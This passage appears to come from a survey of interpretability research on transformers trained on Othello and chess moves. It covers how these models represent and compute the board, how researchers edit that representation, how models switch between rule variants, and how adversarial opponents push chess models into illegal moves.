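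It is less certain how much the model relies on the represented board in ordinary play, especially late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues found their edits less effective in late positions and suggested that the model might switch to surface statistics, although Chiu and colleagues suspect that the similarity measure itself behaves differently when few moves remain. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most squares are full and the empty ones are increasingly likely to be legal moves, so the model may have a simpler way to find them. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in late positions, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, so the represented board can evidently override such a shortcut even if the model has one.

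## How the Othello model works out the board

Editing the represented board changes Othello-GPT's next move, but this does not show how the early layers compute the board from a list of moves, or how the later layers compute the legal moves from the board. The model might apply general rules that treat every square alike, or combine many shortcuts that each cover a small part of the board. Researchers could change a general rule in one place, but they would have to find and change shortcuts one by one.

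Othello-GPT has to work out the board afresh at every token position, from the moves themselves and from partial results at earlier positions. An ordinary Othello program keeps a single board. After each move it checks the eight directions from the new disc, flips the trapped discs and stores the result. Othello-GPT has too few layers to update a board this way. If the board after move 20 is complete at the sixth layer, the token position for move 21 can read it only from the seventh layer onwards, which is too late if the board after move 21 also has to be complete by the sixth. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take about as many layers as there are moves. The model has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

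### From moves to discs

The simplest part is finding the empty squares. Apart from the four in the centre, a square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared in the list. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information from earlier positions to the current one. To show this, Nanda and colleagues calculated what a head writes when it attends to a move m:

played(m) = E(m) · V · O,

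where E(m) is the token's initial vector and V and O are the matrices through which the head passes it. They compared the result with the "empty" direction that their probe had found for the same square. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares. In other words, the heads write "not empty". A probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads have acted and 98.9% immediately afterwards.

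Nanda and colleagues found that other heads attend only to alternate moves. Unless a player passes, the latest move and every second move before it belong to the player who has just moved, and the rest belong to the player about to move. These heads can therefore collect "my" moves or "your" moves without representing black and white, which fits the way the model encodes the discs.

A disc can change colour after it is placed, so knowing who placed it is not enough to determine its current colour. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move flipped. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed discs and false alarms, rose from 75 out of 100 at the first layer to 97 at the sixth.

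They also tested whether the model uses this information. In the opening from the previous section, Black plays C5 and flips D5 from white to black. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for D5 should make the model choose moves as if D5 were still white. Over many such cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. The model evidently uses something along this direction. However, a disc that the opponent has just flipped always counts as "yours", so the "flipped" direction may overlap with the "yours" direction, and some of the effect may come from that overlap.

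A disc may have last changed colour many moves ago, so the model also needs information about earlier flips. Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) describes attention heads that supply it. When one of these heads attends to an earlier move that flipped a disc, the head's output affects whether the model represents that disc as "mine" or "yours" at the current move. Different heads cover different regions of the board. The same operation serves many squares, so it is closer to a general procedure than a rule for one square would be.

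Maar also found neurons that activate when a particular disc has to flip, but could not explain flipping by these neurons alone. With all the other neurons switched off, the model no longer flipped discs correctly.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) provides further evidence that earlier positions prepare information for later ones. It compares an ordinary six-layer Othello model with a "myopic" one, in which each position learns only from the error in its own prediction, and not from errors at later positions that read from it. The myopic model represented the board much less well. However, it also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately, so its poor board representation may partly result from generally worse training.

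### The bag of heuristics

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and three colleagues, working under Nanda in the MATS research training programme, proposed that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that are each limited to a few squares. They could not rule out that the model also contains a compact general algorithm, but thought it unlikely.

The main example is a neuron in the second layer. Its rule is that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours", meaning the opponent's. These squares run down the fourth column from the top edge. If A4 traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, all three belong to the opponent afterwards. But A4 may instead trap discs along the top row or a diagonal. The column then stays the same, and the rule can be wrong.

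*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note behind the proposal, follows this neuron through 50 games. It stayed inactive in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty. In seven others, it activated even though at least one of the discs on those squares belonged to the player about to move, which pushed the representation the wrong way. Later layers corrected this each time, by the fifth layer at the latest.

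The note also traces how the model checks B4. Three attention heads in the first layer carry the information that someone has played there. If nobody has, a neuron in the same layer activates and suppresses the A4 neuron. How the model checks C4 remains unknown.

No single rule determines who owns a disc. In the move the note examines most closely, the A4 rule accounts for only 20 to 25% of the change in C4's represented owner between the first two layers. Two other neurons that respond to similar situations also contribute. Lin and colleagues saw the represented owner of a square switch back and forth across the early layers before stabilizing, as expected if many imperfect rules were adding up.

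Choosing legal moves also involves local neurons. A move is legal if it traps a line of one to six discs. There are 1,036 such patterns across all squares, directions and lengths, including some for the centre squares, where nobody can play. For about three-quarters of these patterns, Lin and colleagues found a single neuron in the fifth to seventh layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly. Each of these neurons responds only to patterns that make one particular square legal. They also found neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

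Some parts look redundant. A smaller model trained on a six-by-six board has an attention head in its third layer that mostly records whether anyone has played D5, although this information can already be read for every square after the first attention layer.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

Lin and colleagues identified the neurons partly by hand. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move, or the discs it flipped. They trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions in a row. They then turned the branches that led to high activation into readable rules, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal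 is yours, and the one after that is mine".

In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² > 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The other neurons may be less rule-like, or may follow rules that take more than four questions to express. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activation, the model's performance dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

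They also tested whether the neurons are specific to particular patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern and measured the effect on positions that contained only that pattern. As a control, they also measured the effect on positions that contained only the second pattern. Results were clearer for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block.

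| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Matching pattern, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value (% of positions) | 28.7 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Fell below 1% of its original value (% of positions) | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

Singh and colleagues summarise the difference as roughly five- to tenfold, which holds for the stricter thresholds on the outer squares. The average fall in probability, however, was only about twice as large as in the control. The neurons favour particular patterns, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without those neurons. One reason may be that the test excluded only the control pattern, so a third line of discs could have kept the move legal. Singh and colleagues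 themselves conclude that they are missing other mechanisms that predict the same moves.

### Moves that appear before the board

Nanda and colleagues applied both their board probes and the model's final step, which turns activations into move scores, to every layer. From about move 30, they could often read the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This would not happen if the model always worked out the board first.

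Requiring all 64 squares to be correct might have been too strict, since a legal move depends on only a few of them. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, and then only the squares that make each move legal. The moves still often came first. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. Either the model needs a complete board less by then, or it has learned another way to find moves because the board is hard to compute after so many flips.

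A shortcut alone cannot determine these late moves, because editing the model's internal board still changes them as expected. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may contain several circuits. Simple ones would produce a first estimate in the early layers, and later layers would use the board to refine it. This would explain both results, but the edits cannot show how often the refinement changes the estimate in ordinary play.

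### Is a bag of heuristics a world model?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell says the probe and edit results impressed her, and she accepts that the represented board affects the moves. But she thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use for answering questions. She argues that if Lin and colleagues are right about the heuristics, Othello-GPT resembles Ptolemy's epicycles more than an orrery. Its predictions are mostly accurate, but it is tied to one version of the game and could not easily adapt to, say, a ten-by-ten board.

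The heuristics can also be seen as the way a transformer builds a world model. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires that the board be readable and that the output depend on it, but it doesn't restrict how the earlier layers compute the board. Singh and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as rule-like computation based on a linear world model, alongside other processes that are harder to describe.

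The architecture supports this reading to some extent. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the list of moves, but it represents the squares of the board as directions within one vector, so checking for a diagonal trap at A1 takes different weights from checking for one at H8. Even a general rule would have to appear as many local parts. Similarly, when a computer runs a program that loops over the squares, someone who saw only the processor's operations would find a long series of local checks. Locality alone is therefore weak evidence against a general rule. It matters more whether the local parts are all instances of one short rule.

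By that standard, the neurons that detect legal moves come close to being instances of the real rule, each for its own square. The A4 neuron does not, because it doesn't take into account who held B4 and C4 before the move, and that determines whether they can flip. It implements a heuristic that is usually right, and the model relies on other components to correct its errors.

Testing their predictions could distinguish the two readings more clearly. If the local parts follow one scheme, the A4 neuron should have counterparts around the board, such as its mirror image across the long diagonal, a neuron for D1, D2, D3 and D4. A loose collection of shortcuts would have gaps and irregularities, and should fail in the particular kinds of position where several approximations go wrong together.

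The errors loosely fit the second prediction. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises through the game to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the model's very low error rate, which counts only its most probable move. Late positions come after more flips, so approximate rules have had more chances to fail, but Cao and colleagues did not trace the errors to particular rules.

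Cao and colleagues also fed the model illegal moves and found that linear probes on its activations could distinguish these from legal ones. The probes could also tell whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped nothing, or would have been legal only for the other player. The probes' directions apply across the board, not just to one square, which points towards a more general mechanism. This does not show that a single computation produces the information, since many local detectors could write to the same direction. Cao and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses this information.

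Mitchell's prediction about a larger board is harder to test directly, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares. The test would have to measure how much further training the model needs. A model that had learned a general procedure should adapt after relatively few games, while one that relied on separate shortcuts would have to learn new ones for each added square.

### The same result in other models

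Models that learned different shortcuts might represent the game quite differently. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and examined whether each had learned the board's layout.

Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which means matching a model's internal features to the things they stand for, here the squares of a board, without labelled examples of the match. The paper has no separate table for this measure, so the figure is hard to assess. A more informative result comes from aligning the features that different models had learned, which turned out to be highly similar. Yuan and Søgaard take this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work offered.

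The similarity suggests that the original findings were not peculiar to one network. It is weaker evidence that the models represent the board itself, because they all learned from the same kind of games. Which moves tend to occur close together depends partly on the board's layout, and the models could have learned similar features from that pattern alone. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit any activations, so their results do not show whether the other models use what they represent.

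One test has a model generate two consecutive moves instead of one. The model has its own first move as input when it chooses the second, so the test is close to the ordinary task one move later. The test was intended to show how well the model understands strategy, but it scores whether moves are legal, which requires no strategy.

### What the mechanism means for editing

State edits can work whether the model works out the board with a general procedure or with heuristics, because the neurons that detect legal moves respond to the represented board. Singh and colleagues also trained decision trees on the board as the probes read it, instead of the true board, and these predicted the neurons' activity about equally well. Changing one disc in the represented board therefore affects every neuron that depends on that disc, without anyone having to identify those neurons first.

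The mechanism also helps explain why edits have to cover several layers. Many components at different depths contribute to the model's representation of who owns a disc, and those that act after an edit still respond to the original moves. A second complete copy of the board could cause the same difficulty, but Singh and colleagues found no sign of one at the end of the sixth layer. They removed the directions their probes had used for each square and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three options. This test would have missed a copy that only a nonlinear probe could read, or one at another token position.

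Beckmann and Queloz take Othello-GPT as evidence that a language model can keep an internal model of a changing situation up to date. This describes the results fairly, but it could suggest that the model stores a single board and updates it with each move. The model works out the board again at every position, so researchers should not expect an edit at one move to carry over fully to the next. To keep a disc flipped for the rest of the game, they would probably have to repeat the edit at each new position.

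Rules are harder to edit. To make Othello-GPT play a version of the game in which diagonal lines trap nothing, a researcher would have to disable the neurons that detect diagonal patterns, which make up 364 of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, while sparing those for rows and columns. The early layers would also need changes because they flip discs along diagonals. Even for a single pattern on an outer square, switching off the matching neurons cut the move's probability by more than 90% in only about a third of positions. Removing a whole rule this way would take a lot of work and would probably leave parts of it in force.

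## Changing the position and changing the rules in variants of Othello

A model that has learned two versions of Othello must have some way of selecting which rules to apply, so researchers can try to change that selection instead of disabling a rule one neuron at a time. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of Othello variants to see whether such a model keeps one internal board or two, and what makes it follow one game rather than the other.

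They define a game as a triplet,

g = (B₀, V, U).

B₀ is the starting board. The legality rule V takes a board and returns the moves a player may make on it. The update rule U takes a move and a board and returns the next board. Three variants depart from the ordinary game, which they call Classic:

| Game | Starting board | Legal moves | Effect of a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Four discs in the centre | Must trap a line of discs | All trapped discs flip |
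| NoMidFlip | As Classic | As Classic | Only the two end discs of each trapped line flip |
| DelFlank | Discs spread out | Next to one of the player's own discs | Trapped discs leave the board |
| Iago | As Classic | As Classic | As Classic, but with scrambled tokens for the squares |

The models have the same size as Othello-GPT. Each learned from 20 million games of one variant, or from 40 million games split equally between two. No token names the game, so a mixed model has to infer it from the moves. Chawla and colleagues scored predictions by

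α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖R),

where P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the model's, R is a uniform guess, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Every model scored above 0.98 on the games it had learned, and learning a second game cost only about half a percent.

### One board for several games

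Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes for the two games in each mixed model, then edited discs by vector addition. On NoMidFlip and DelFlank boards, edits made with Classic's probe worked nearly as well as edits made with those games' own probes. Each model therefore represents the board in largely the same way for both of its games, and a researcher can change a disc without knowing which game's rules the model is applying.

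Such a state edit does not change the rules, so the same edit has different consequences in different games. Changing D5 from "yours" to "mine" in DelFlank should make the empty squares around D5 legal moves. In Classic, it should affect only moves along lines through D5.

The two games' probe directions are not identical. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.95 for Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, but only about 0.67 for Classic and DelFlank. Two sets of directions can also have the same internal arrangement while pointing different ways. To check for this, Chawla and colleagues used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation (or reflection) R that brings one set c₁, c₂, … as close as possible to the other set v₁, v₂, …:

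minimise Σ ‖R cᵢ − vᵢ‖².

For example, suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one game, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the other. Each feature's two directions have a similarity of zero, but rotating the first game's directions 90 degrees counterclockwise makes them match the second game's exactly. If the second game's directions were 30 degrees apart instead of 90, no rotation could match them, because rotations preserve angles.

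Classic and Iago are a real case of this kind. Their probe directions have a similarity of 0.03, no higher than chance, but it rises to 0.98 after a rotation aligns them. Some of that rise comes from the method, because a rotation can partly align even unrelated sets of 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space. Randomly shuffled directions reach 0.68 after alignment, which serves as the baseline. DelFlank also exceeds this baseline, with a similarity above 0.90 in most layers.

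Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to the activations themselves, pooled over all layers and positions. They gave the model a game in Classic tokens, rotated the residual stream at one layer, and scored the output as Iago moves. The score was −2.9 without the rotation, far worse than guessing, but nearly perfect when they applied it at any of the first seven layers. When they applied it at the eighth, the score was high at the start of a game and then declined, probably because no later layers remain to process the rotated activations.

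An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, kept the rules of Othello fixed and trained models on games written in two vocabularies. When the vocabularies had no tokens in common, a probe trained on one read the other's board with 53% accuracy, about what it would score by always answering "empty". Two shared tokens raised this to 97%. Edits followed the same pattern:

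| Average errors after an edit | Boards not aligned | Boards aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from the same vocabulary | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Probe from the other vocabulary | 2.75 | 0.20 |
| No edit | 2.68 | 2.68 |

The two results are compatible, because Hua and colleagues did not try rotating the activations. Classic and Iago also look unrelated before rotation, so the unaligned vocabularies may have had a similarity that only rotation would reveal. Orientation still matters for editing, because a direction taken from one game or vocabulary won't make a useful change in another if it points the wrong way.

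Aligned boards do not guarantee that lasting changes made by further training in one vocabulary carry over to another. When Hua and colleagues trained a model further in one vocabulary, its predictions in the other improved only if both had a common set of output tokens. Aligned boards and eight shared tokens were not enough. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found a similar limit in a model trained on seven geometric tasks about the same 5,075 cities. Park added 100 invented cities by training the model further on one task at a time. The model could use cities learned through the angle task in all seven tasks, but it could use cities learned through the distance task only for distances. Activation edits may therefore transfer between tasks where weight edits do not.

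### Rules that make the board harder to edit

The rules also affect whether the board can be edited at all. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained separate models on Othello and three simpler variants, which allow any move next to one of the player's own discs, remove flips, or do both. Their edit index compares the model's output with the original and edited boards on the squares whose legality should change. It runs from −1, when the output matches the original board, to +1, when it matches the edited one.

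| Game | Linear probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent moves, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent moves, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard moves, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probe skill is the share of a simple guesser's errors that the probe avoids. The inverse map is a small network that converts a board into an activation vector, which replaces the model's own.

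The last game shows most clearly why a board that can be read from a model's activations may still be hard to edit. Without flips, standard play always fills the same checkerboard, so each square determines the colour of its disc. The model never has to represent colour separately from position, and nothing in its training indicates what effect a disc of the other colour would have there. The third game is less clear-cut, because colour still affects which moves are legal. In that game, an inverse map fitted to a single point in the game reached +0.86, so the right activations existed even though the general edits failed. A failed edit therefore does not prove that the model doesn't use the board.

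### Openings that fit two games

Classic and NoMidFlip produce the same board until someone traps at least three discs in a line. Suppose row C contains a black disc on C1, white discs on C2 to C4, and nothing else. Black plays C5:

| Row C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | black | white | white | white | | |
| After, Classic | black | black | black | black | black | |
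| After, NoMidFlip | black | black | white | black | black | |

In NoMidFlip, White can now play C6, trapping C4 and C5 against C3. In Classic, C6 is illegal unless it traps something along another line. The same list of moves is legal in both games but leads to different boards and different legal next moves.

The next moves provide evidence about the game. Since the program chooses evenly among the legal moves, the probability of a game g after a list of moves s is

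P(g | s) ∝ P(g) × Π 1/nₖ(g),

where nₖ(g) is the number of legal moves that g offered at move k. If White has 8 options in Classic and 10 in NoMidFlip, and plays one that is legal in both, the odds shift by 10 to 8 in favour of Classic. The best forecast of the following move weights each game's legal moves by that game's probability, so the model needs information from both boards.

The model does this without storing two complete boards. Chawla and colleagues compared the two games' probe directions for each square and found that they differ most where the games most often disagree. The probability of disagreement explains 35% of the variation in how far the directions differ at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% by layer 8, so the representations separate mainly after layer 5. The directions for "empty" stay almost identical, because in both games an occupied square never becomes empty again.

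### The circuit that decides between them

Linear probes can also read the probability of each game. In the first four layers, they do no better than a probe that receives only the moves, but from layer 5 on, they are about 90% accurate. To find what causes the improvement, Chawla and colleagues tracked the margin, which is the probe's score for the correct game minus its score for the other one.

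The first three layers carry only a weak signal, about 19% of the margin present after layer 4. The layer-4 MLP amplifies it roughly fivefold, and attention in layer 5 then adds the largest single increase. Switching off components one at a time gives a consistent picture:

| Component switched off | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Layer-4 MLP | 3.97 |
| Layer-5 attention, all heads | 1.58 |
| Layer-5 attention, head 5 only | 1.77 |
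| Layer-5 attention, next strongest head | 0.17 |
| Layer-5 MLP | 1.16 |

The first figure includes indirect effects, since the layer-5 components receive less useful input when the layer-4 MLP is off. Removing head 5 alone does slightly more damage than removing the whole attention layer, presumably because the other heads have a small opposite effect.

The layer-4 MLP mainly adds information about squares whose state differs between the games. For these squares, its output points towards the disc's state in the correct game with an average strength of 2.16, compared with almost zero for other squares. In the example above, it should add information about C3 but not C1. Head 5 then converts this information into a form that later layers can use, and the layer-5 MLP strengthens it.

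### Switching the rules

To test whether this circuit controls the choice, Chawla and colleagues learned a direction from Classic to NoMidFlip for each component and added it on new openings that fit both games. They measured Classic's share of the probability on moves that are legal in exactly one of the two games. The share was 0.48 without an edit. Steering the full circuit towards Classic raised it to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. As a control, they steered the runner-up head in layer 5 along its own learned direction, which left the share at its baseline.

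The edit therefore works in both directions but is nearly complete only towards NoMidFlip. Even with strong steering towards Classic, about a third of the distinguishing probability stays on NoMidFlip's moves.

It is also a limited kind of rule edit. Classic and NoMidFlip have the same legality rule, so they would allow the same moves on the same board. They differ in the update rule, so the edit has to make the model choose moves as if past captures had followed the other rule. A related experiment suggests that the edit does not do this by rewriting every disc on which the games disagree, which would be a large state edit. Adding one overall game direction at layer 5 made the model favour NoMidFlip's moves, but the accuracy of the NoMidFlip board probes barely changed, even on the squares where the games disagree. Information about both boards seems to remain available, with the edit changing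 how much weight each receives. The tests cover only the next move, so they do not show whether the model would apply the new update rule to later captures.

Ordinary accuracy tests would barely detect the circuit's effect. When it was switched off, the probability the model put on legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

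A simpler task separates rule and state more cleanly. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one and on the chain's table of probabilities. When the set was small enough to memorise, the model computed its prediction as

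π = ψ(s, φ),

where s is the current state and φ is an average over all the neighbouring pairs of states so far, which identifies the chain. Gibson and colleagues copied φ from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A. The model kept A's current state but predicted the next one from B's table. The separation is easier here than in Othello, because the current state is simply the latest token and the model does not have to work it out.

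### When one game crowds out the other

A DelFlank game can rarely be mistaken for a Classic one for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one beyond move 12. Longer sequences that fit both games almost certainly come from Classic, so a DelFlank board would hardly ever help the model with them.

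On these sequences, the model treats the game as Classic. At layer 5, the Classic probe decodes the board with about 99% accuracy, and the DelFlank probe with only 67.1%. Adding the DelFlank direction at layer 5 has almost no effect on the model's moves. Adding it at layer 2 or 3 shifts them strongly towards DelFlank early in the game, achieving about 75% of the possible improvement in α, but this falls to about 30% by move 30. These earlier edits also partly restore the suppressed DelFlank board, raising the DelFlank probe's accuracy at layer 5 to 77.4% after an edit at layer 2 and 75.8% after one at layer 3.

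The right layer for a rule edit therefore depends on how the model resolves the conflict. For NoMidFlip, editing at layer 5 works because information about both boards is still available there to be weighted. For DelFlank, most of the alternative board is missing by layer 5, so the edit must come early enough for later layers to compute that board. Even then, the recovery is only partial. A researcher who tried only layer 5 could wrongly conclude that the model had no usable representation of the second game.

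### Larger sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues tested only one small architecture and only equal mixtures of two games, and they trained each model once. Unequal mixtures could well produce more early commitment, since they also make one game improbable from the start, but nobody has tested this on their models.

More than two games may also be much harder to learn. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on number sequences in which a rule computes each number from the previous two. A two-layer model learned ten rules when a tag named the rule at every step, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the numbers. Larger models learned three without tags. No model learned four without tags when all the rules appeared together from the start, but the two-layer model learned four when the researchers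 introduced them one by one.

All these rule edits steer the model between rules it has already learned. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, suggest why the same method may not produce a new one. Their models have one direction for each familiar Markov chain and represent uncertainty about which chain applies as a weighted average of these directions. Setting the weights by hand steers the predictions. But models trained on enough different chains handle unfamiliar ones through a separate, nearly perpendicular set of directions. Removing the directions for the main familiar chains erased all of the model's gain from context on those chains, but only 13% of its gain on unfamiliar ones. If Othello models work similarly, steering between Classic and NoMidFlip would not produce a third game with its own rule for flipping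 discs.

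## Chess, poker and hidden processes, where the model must estimate what it is not told

Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, and a list of moves completely determines the board position. Records of human play also depend on things the moves do not determine, such as the players' skill, and in poker most of the cards are hidden. A model can predict such records better if it estimates the missing information. Researchers have read such estimates from the activations of several models, but have edited few of those estimates.

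### Tracking the pieces in chess

The first evidence that language models can follow a chess game came from their behaviour alone. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, so "f1b5" moves a piece from f1 to b5. If the input stops after "f1", the model must name the destination. In one of their positions, a bishop on f1 can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Answering "g1" would suggest the model had lost track of which piece was on f1, since bishops move only diagonally.

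They also inserted the letter of the moving piece before some of the moves in training, so that they could later give the model a game followed by "N", for knight, and see which starting square it predicted. A model trained on 200,000 games predicted a correct square 100% of the time when the game continued with that kind of piece, and 99.6% of the time when it did not. It was less accurate on destinations, which were legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the game and 91.9% of the time for other pieces. With only 15,000 training games, the 97.7% figure fell to 74%.

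These answers show that the model has information about the position, but not where or in what form. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) examined the internal activity of transformers with 8 and 16 layers. He trained them on 16 million human games played on Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation with one character per token. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one no longer matched any game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

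Linear probes sorted each square into 13 classes, one for empty squares and one for each kind of piece on each side. As in Othello, Karvonen labelled the sides "mine" and "yours". The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues' editing methods had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games, and Karvonen suspected that the model had seen too few games. His chess dataset was about 120 times larger, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the game was also different.

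### Removing a piece

To edit the position, Karvonen first let the model choose a move. He then removed the piece it was about to move by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream at several layers. The list of moves in the input stayed the same. For each of 5,000 positions, he sampled five new moves and checked whether they were legal on the board without the piece.

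| Moves by the 16-layer model | Legal on the original board (%) | Legal on the edited board (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| With the edit | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The table suggests that the edit did more than stop the model from moving the missing piece. Stopping those moves could raise the score on the edited board even if the model did not represent the square as empty, because they are the main reason the unedited model scores badly there. But after the edit, 92.0% of the moves were legal on the edited board and only 85.4% on the original one, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone, such as moves onto the square it had left. The unedited model made almost no moves of this kind.

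The chess edits were less successful than those in Othello, nearly all of which produced exactly the right list of legal moves. About one chess move in twelve was still illegal, even though the test was easier, since it checked a few sampled moves instead of the whole list. When Karvonen removed a pawn from c2, it disappeared from the probe's output, but the other pawns became less distinct. Trying many edit strengths for every move and keeping one that worked raised the success rate to about 98%. That is an upper bound, because the researcher has to know the right answer to choose the strength, but it suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the strength of the edit rather than its direction.

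The choice of layer mattered as much as in Othello. In the 8-layer model, editing only the fifth layer gave 85.5% legal moves, close to the 90.4% from editing four layers. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% with no edit.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Aaron Mei and colleagues as further support. Mei and colleagues also used linear decoders to read pieces and squares from a chess model, and their edits shifted move probabilities in predictable ways.

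### A direction for playing strength

A game record doesn't include the players' skill level, but skill affects which moves come next. Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish games by players with Elo ratings (the usual measure of chess strength) below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Predicting exact ratings gave a less clear result because most players in the data had similar ratings. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network.

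He then computed a difference-in-means direction from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Adding it should make the model play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should make the model play like a weaker one. The table gives the model's percentage score against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No edit | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
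|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the direction made the model play worse, but this is weak evidence because almost any damage to a network does the same. Karvonen did check, however, that over 98% of the model's moves stayed legal. The gains from adding the direction are more informative. They were small from the normal start and large after random moves. The probe's output suggests why, since it classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as played by weak players. The model had learned to predict what people would play, so after a senseless opening it would predict more weak moves. Adding the direction corrected that estimate and recovered ability that the model already had.

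Unlike removing a pawn, this edit leaves the position and the legal moves unchanged, but it changes how the model chooses among those moves.

### Forcing a chess model into illegal moves

A chess model that usually makes legal moves in ordinary games can still have serious gaps. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves. They trained 24 chess models on different sets of human, computer and random games, and tested each against opponents that tried to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective opponent checked all its legal moves and played the one after which the model gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

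None of the 24 models was sound. For those trained on the largest datasets, between 99.75% and 99.98% of moves in ordinary test games were legal. Yet the opponent got a model trained on ten million random games to make an illegal move in 97% of attempts. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in just under 40% of attempts, but this rose to 86% when Balogh and Jelasity began the games with 60 random moves. They conclude that this model had avoided illegal moves by keeping to familiar positions, and had not learned the general rules.

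They also doubt that the probed board affects the choice of move. For each model, they compared the change in activations that would improve the probe's reading with the change that would improve the next prediction, and found the two directions almost perpendicular. Training the model and the probe together did not make the models noticeably sounder.

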